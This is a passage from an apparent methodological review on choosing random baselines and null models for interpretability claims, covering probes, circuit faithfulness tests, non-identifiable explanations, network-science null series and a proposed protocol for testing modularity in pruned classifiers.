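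*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task because its random tags never depend on context, whereas real words can be ambiguous ("run" can be a noun or a verb). The control may therefore be easier than the task it is supposed to match, in which case subtracting its score would understate what the activations contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the baseline for probes.

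### Circuits against random subgraphs

Circuit studies avoid one weakness of probes because they intervene on the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges carry one node's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the model's input to its output.

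To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to decide what the missing edges should carry. They can carry zeros, or values from a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. In one task, the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19", and should choose a year after 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that constraint and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. The circuit receives the original prompt, and the missing edges carry values from the altered one. If the circuit's score stays close to the whole model's, the circuit is faithful.

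A circuit's faithfulness needs a baseline because an arbitrary piece of the model might be nearly as faithful. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each had a chosen number of edges. A real circuit passed if its probability of being more faithful than a random one was significantly above 90%, which required beating at least 96 of the 100.

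Researchers tested four circuits that earlier work had found in trained models. All four beat random circuits, even much larger ones. The circuits for comparing years and for working out who received an object beat random circuits 90% the size of the model. The circuits for continuing repeated text and for completing code documentation beat random circuits 30% the size of the model.

Outperforming a random circuit is limited evidence for a discovered circuit, because one missing edge can break a behaviour. If a behaviour needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each independently with probability 0.9, it contains all 20 only about 12% of the time. The comparison shows that the discovered circuit contains important edges, but the circuit may also contain unimportant ones, and the model may have other ways to do the task.

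Shi and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole model outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the whole model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit matters more than edges from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. About half the edges in the circuit for comparing years could be removed without making it less faithful. Passing the first two tests means only that the study found no significant difference or dependence, and it did not measure how often the tests would miss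 a real one.

Removing a circuit is also an unreliable test by itself. For the two circuits that failed every test, replacing the entire model's activations with activations from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This effect disappeared when the researchers set the activations to zero instead, so the method of removal caused it.

Later studies have mostly kept the easier comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beats all 100, so the test can't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. *Query Circuits* (2025) tests both the circuit and the rest of the model, and describes this as standard practice. But the rest of the model performed badly whichever method found the circuit, even when the circuits differed in quality.

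Random subgraphs also don't account for the search that produced the circuit. A discovery method examines many edges and keeps those that help most, so its result should beat a random draw even if the gains are partly accidental. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) builds a null that accounts for this by exchanging the labels within pairs of examples and repeating the entire selection procedure, much as Filan and colleagues repeated their clustering on every shuffled network. The paper notes that beating this null still doesn't show that the selected components are minimal or unique.

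Faithfulness can also rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. In some cases, the more faithful circuit performed worse on new data, so selecting by faithfulness would have rejected the better circuit.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with a perfect baseline, a researcher can't choose between two circuits that are each sufficient to produce the model's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The model therefore always outputs X.

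If we set either A or B to 0, the other alone still gives the right output, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but can't decide between {A} and {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. This is non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. None of the three circuits is a false positive. Each would beat the empty circuit in any comparison, and more data of the same kind would still fit all three equally well.

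A different intervention distinguishes these circuits. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} excludes A, so it wrongly predicts 0, and {A} makes the same error when we force B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts every result correctly. This example is easy because we know which nodes to force. In a large model, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

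Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to search completely. In a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 59 circuits that reproduced the gate. They then looked for every consistent way to assign a logic gate to each neuron in those circuits and found 114,230 interpretations, an average of nearly 2,000 per circuit.

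One five-neuron circuit had 24 interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and its neighbour computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). In the other half, they swap roles. Both readings fit because each neuron's activity has one level when both inputs are 0, another when both are 1, and an intermediate level otherwise. Putting the cutoff between 0 and 1 below the intermediate level makes the neuron a NAND gate, and putting it above makes the neuron a NOR gate. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from forcing graded activity into two values. Describing the neuron as roughly counting its active inputs would cover both readings.

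Starting with the algorithm instead of the circuit reduced the number of explanations, but four logical formulas for XOR still fitted the same network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas and tried to match each formula's steps to groups of neurons. To test a match, they copied a group's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted.

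They also found several incompatible explanations for random networks, including networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Here a random network is a poor null model. If its weights compute XOR, they do so by some mechanism, and a circuit that describes that mechanism is correct even though training didn't produce it. The circuit would be a false positive only if it appeared to explain a computation that the network doesn't perform. That can happen when the method of matching neurons to an algorithm is too flexible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations for random networks. Comparison with random networks would expose that error, but it would not help researchers choose among the four formulas for XOR.

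Repeating the search on new data can reveal some of the ambiguity. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, searches for each circuit again on three samples of data and reports the average overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. This score also needs a baseline, because two random sets that each contain half of a model's edges overlap by about one third. A low overlap may mean that several circuits fit, but a high overlap doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since a search that always examines A before B will keep finding {A}.

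## Choosing and reporting a baseline

To be testable, the claim "this network is modular" needs a comparison of the form "X exceeds what Y alone would produce", where X is the structure of interest and Y is a simpler explanation. The null model must keep Y and destroy X. For example, to test whether certain neurons connect preferentially to one another, the null model keeps every neuron's total weight and randomises which neurons connect.

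*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) revises a vague claim until it can be tested. The first version says that neurons responding to particular features, such as curves, are the "foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no precise meaning. The second version predicts that such neurons exist, but gives no baseline for how many would exist by chance. The final version predicts that switching off a curve-selective neuron will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes the rival explanation that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

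### Matching nulls to claims

The table below applies this form to common claims about trained networks. It is a proposal, although most of its nulls are already in use.

| Claim | Simpler explanation | Null that keeps the simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is due to learning | Architecture, inputs and the size of the weights | Several copies of the network with re-randomised weights |
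| The structure is specific to this task | Training of any kind | Networks trained in the same way on shuffled labels or other data |
| The structure is in the wiring, beyond neuron strength | Layers, and each neuron's links and total weight | Strength-preserving rewiring between adjacent layers |
| The result comes from the model and not the text | Word identity, frequency and length | The same analysis using only those properties of the text |
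| A probe has found this particular concept | The probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels | Random categories matched for frequency and length |
| An SAE's learned directions matter | The trained network's activations | An SAE with a frozen random encoder or decoder |
| Two networks represent inputs alike | Layer width and the search for the best pair of layers | Shuffled pairings, with the search repeated |
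| A direction controls the output | Any disturbance of the same size | Random directions of the same length in the same layer |

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, includes a table that pairs each control with the alternative explanation it addresses. For example, shifting the recording in time relative to the text shows how much slow trends could contribute.

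The first two rows of the proposed table are easy to confuse because a network with random weights lacks all the effects of training, including those that any training data would produce. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) separates them in a study of how well small language models predict brain responses to language. It uses random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. It tests whether the content of the training data matters by comparing models trained on simple stories with models trained on code, using the same training and evaluation procedures for both.

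The fourth row has an older precedent in image classifiers. Morcos and Leavitt recount how Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image most important to a network's decision. Many of these methods highlighted nearly the same parts after the researchers re-randomised the network. The results were often very similar to those of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network.

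*Learning to Read Out* (2026) combines several of these controls. It trains probes to recognise WordNet categories at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. One control is a probe that uses only simple properties of each token, such as its frequency, length and capitalisation. Another replaces each category with random tokens that have similar properties, and a third shuffles the labels among similar tokens. The properties also include the length of the token's vector, which the model learned, so these controls are stricter than ones based on the text alone.

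### Published proposals for standards

The broadest reporting scheme comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Researchers would begin by declaring which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure the fit. They would then report:

- how much error remains in the best explanation
- whether other explanations fit equally well
- how much the result varies with the seed, the data and the analysis choices
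- how it compares with explicit computational nulls
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic

Under the scheme, researchers can still declare a target that favours their preferred explanation, but readers can see that choice and treat it as an assumption.

Other proposals each cover one method. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAE results with those from randomised networks, and also measuring how abstract the latents are. Korznikov and colleagues suggest SAEs with some parts frozen at random values as a sanity check, and Gröger and colleagues suggest calibrating similarity scores against shuffled pairings. These baselines test different claims, so none can replace the others.

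Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop shared guidelines through a public platform, where researchers would also post replications and negative results. One of their example guidelines is to run each method on null baselines and check that its results get worse. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Their motivating case is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right. A random baseline probably wouldn't have settled that dispute, since a partly correct account should beat chance. *Position* (2026) recommends that papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, which is closer to what was needed to resolve it.

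These proposals are not yet normal practice. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed missing baselines among the field's problems, noting that many methods have not been systematically compared with simpler alternatives, such as random activations, single neurons or tests of the model's behaviour.

### Testing against the strongest rival

A null model is easy to beat if it omits what everyone already knows. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov argues that a proposed discovery should have to beat a benchmark model that includes all important existing knowledge about the phenomenon and is otherwise random.

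Rubinov shows the difference on an artificial cortical network with a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The core's score was 3.02. Random networks that kept each node's number of connections had a median score of 2.72, significantly lower than the core's (p < 0.01). When the random networks also kept the known modules, the median was 3.00 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36). The core is therefore what we would expect from the modules and connection counts, and reporting it as a separate discovery would be redundant.

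Of 235 articles on brain networks, about 140 used a model from network science. Rubinov judged that 56% of those contained at least one circular analysis of this sort. Rubinov made these judgements alone and did not assess how much each circular analysis affected its study's conclusions.

The remedy is harder to apply to trained networks in one respect, because researchers haven't agreed on a benchmark model for them. The experiments on weights suggest that the benchmark should preserve the layers, the sizes of the weights and each neuron's total weight. For language model activations, it should preserve token identity and frequency, word co-occurrence and the covariance of the activations. A null that preserves all of these at once may be slow or impossible to sample, as Rubinov concedes for complicated benchmarks in general. A practical substitute is to take the highest threshold from several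 separate nulls, as in the strictest test in Kendiukhov's audit of gene vectors.

A researcher can retrain a small network on shuffled labels, so the strongest baseline can be another trained network. This makes networks easier to study than brains in one respect, since a neuroscientist can't grow the same brain again with different experiences.

Rubinov also answers the objection that benchmark models favour old knowledge, arguing that making new discoveries harder is a strength because it prevents false ones. This argument depends on the old knowledge being sound. If researchers had added small-worldness to a benchmark for image classifiers based on the early correlation graphs, they would have protected a doubtful finding and made better ones harder to detect. A feature should pass its own strict test before it enters the benchmark.

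### When the null keeps too much

A stricter null isn't always a better test. Price, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *People, Places & Things*, counted recurring patterns in networks of the people, institutions and outputs of 23 American energy research programmes. One pattern was an inventor with at least two patents. Their null model rewired the links but kept the number of links of each type at every node. Every inventor therefore had the same number of patents in all 100 random versions, so the count could not change and the z-score was zero by construction (strictly, 0/0). Price and colleagues warn that such a result is no evidence about what causes the pattern. Clusters of publications and patents that cite one another do depend on the wiring, and in 11 programmes their number was more than two standard deviations above the null average.

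*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations of a layer's activations among the nulls that take little compute. Rotation leaves CKA unchanged, and a linear probe trained on the rotated activations can reach the same accuracy as before, so this null would give the same scores as the real activations on both measures. The rotation null is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because rotation mixes their activations.

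Network scientists have a series of nulls, the dk-series, that match the real network increasingly closely. The 0k null keeps only the density of links, which makes it an Erdős–Rényi graph, and the 1k null also keeps the degrees (*Geodesic cycle length distributions in fictional character networks*, 2023). Later nulls keep the degrees of linked pairs, then of connected groups of three, and so on. Each null includes all the information from the previous ones, and the series converges on the real network (*How small are building blocks of complex networks*, 2009). A closer match always requires more constraints (*Systematic Topology Analysis and Generation Using Degree Correlations*).

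How much a match explains depends on where in the series it occurs, and a match only at the end explains nothing. *Quantifying randomness in real networks* (2015) applied the series to six real networks and found them essentially random once the null matched their degrees, degree correlations and clustering, although a few properties required further constraints. This result is informative because a few local statistics account for many other properties.

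For trained networks, it would be reasonable to choose a short series of nulls in advance and report the effect size at each step, including the step where the effect vanishes. *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability* shows why a list of p-values isn't enough. It measured average controllability, which is roughly how easily a brain region's activity can steer the rest of the network. The real brains averaged 22.6, the degree-preserving null 15.7 and the strength-preserving null 19.5. Both nulls differed from the real brains with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶, but the gap was 6.9 for the degree-preserving null and 3.1 for the strength-preserving one.

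Three checks can reveal a null that is too strict. A researcher can look at the spread of the null values, which will be close to zero if the null fixes the statistic. They can also measure how many of the original links or weights remain in place, to see whether the null is nearly a copy of the original network. The most direct check is to plant the structure in a test network and see whether the analysis detects it.

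### A worked example

The following proposed protocol tests whether a pruned image classifier, like the MLPs of Filan and colleagues, is modular. Most of its steps come from published work, but its numerical settings are suggestions.

The claim is that particular neurons connect to one another more than each neuron's number of links and total weight alone would produce.

The researcher's statistic is the n-cut with 12 groups, divided by 12, which is the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. The researcher rescales ReLU neurons to a standard size before computing it, and decides in advance on the smallest difference that matters, such as two percentage points. For comparison, ordinary pruned MLPs trained on MNIST differed from their weight shuffles by 2.5 points, and those with planted modules differed by 29 points.

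**The networks.** The researcher trains and prunes ten networks from different random seeds and keeps all of them, whatever their n-cut.

**The nulls.** Each network gets 100 random versions of each of three kinds, and the clustering algorithm runs afresh on every one:

1. A weight shuffle keeps each layer's collection of weights.
2. A degree-preserving null also keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links, and places the weights at random.
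3. A strength-preserving null also keeps each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight as closely as possible.

Software for the third null exists. *FDTest*, a study of brain dynamics, used a public Python library to preserve incoming and outgoing strengths in a directed network. Running such software separately on each pair of adjacent layers would keep the architecture intact. The researcher should report how closely the incoming and outgoing strengths match those of the original network.

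The claim is tested against the strength-preserving null because this null keeps exactly the properties conceded in the claim. If the null were an adequate description, each trained network would be equally likely to fall on either side of the median of its random versions. The chance that at least nine of the ten networks would be more modular than their medians is then 11/1,024, or about 1%. The effect size is the average gap in percentage points, with a 95% interval calculated from the ten networks. A gap counts as present if at least nine networks are more modular than their medians and the average gap is at least two points. It counts as absent if the whole interval lies below two points. Any other result is inconclusive, and more networks are needed.

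As a check, networks with planted modules should pass the test. A random version drawn from the strength-preserving null should usually fail it when analysed as if it were a trained network.

| Weight shuffle | Degree-preserving | Strength-preserving | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | No gap | No gap | The network divides no more cleanly than the same weights placed at random |
| Gap | No gap | No gap | Unequal numbers of links are enough to explain the score |
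| Gap | Gap | No gap | Unequal total weights are enough to explain the score |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | Particular neurons connect preferentially |
| No gap | No gap | Gap | Particular neurons connect preferentially, but the same weights placed at random would divide about as cleanly or better |

The last row is possible because a null that preserves more of the network can be further from the real value. Networks trained with an L1 penalty, which were less clusterable than their shuffles, might give this result.

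We can't tell from these conclusions whether the task produced the modules. To test this, the researcher would train and prune ten more networks on images with shuffled labels, measure their gaps from the strength-preserving null, and compare those gaps with the original ten networks' gaps. If they are similar, the modules can form without the network learning the real task. This is a realistic possibility, because Filan and colleagues found that networks that memorised random images were also more modular than copies with shuffled weights.

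### Objections

The most common practical objection is that random baselines take too much computation. The worked example needs 3,000 random graphs, but each has fewer than 2,000 nodes, so the computation is small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that testing a large finished model can also take little computation. Shuffling labels or re-randomising one block requires no retraining, and several such nulls need at most one pass through the model. Twenty draws can be enough, but only if the real result beats all of them, as *Learning to Read Out* acknowledges about its own permutations.

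This argument doesn't cover every claim in the table. A frozen SAE needs its own training run, and retraining a leading language model on shuffled data would be far too expensive. Researchers could run the expensive nulls on smaller models of the same family, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew.

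The number of draws needed can also depend on the size of the effect. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits a language model's weights to target particular concepts and compares each edit with a random one of matching size. Averaged over 144 settings, the real edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the random ones 3.1%. *DV-Lens* used one random draw per comparison and notes that this gives no measure of variation between draws. With a gap that large across so many settings, more draws would probably not reverse the result, but they would be needed if the gap were one or two percentage points.

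A second objection is that a researcher with dozens of possible nulls can keep trying them until one gives the desired answer. Fixing the choice before the analysis prevents this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, similarly set numerical thresholds in advance so that the researchers couldn't quietly substitute a weaker claim for one that missed its threshold.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) fixed four nulls in advance to test the claim that a direction in a language model's activations orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers shuffled the roles' labels and kept the direction the same, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. The second test is fairer because the real direction was also fitted to its labels. The study reports both results, whereas a single null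 chosen afterwards could have hidden the difference between them. It also states that the two highest levels were not significantly separated.

Fixed nulls would burden exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its scheme. The exemption should end when an exploratory finding becomes a claim, and researchers should then test the claim on new networks or new data.

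Some researchers hold that an explanation's usefulness for predicting or controlling a model matters more than its statistical significance, and significance is indeed a poor guide to usefulness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compared eight effects with 100 pairs of random directions each. All eight had a p-value of 0.010, the smallest that 100 draws allow, but the effects ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. The study also reports the average and the 95% range of the null values, so readers can judge the size of each effect. Milisav and colleagues likewise distinguish between using random networks to calculate a p-value and using them as a scale for measuring a feature.

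Claims of usefulness also require a baseline. A direction that changes a model's output is of little interest if random directions of the same length change it as much. For practical purposes, the strongest baseline is often the best existing method. A pruning score that beats random selection is of little use to an engineer if removing the smallest weights works better.
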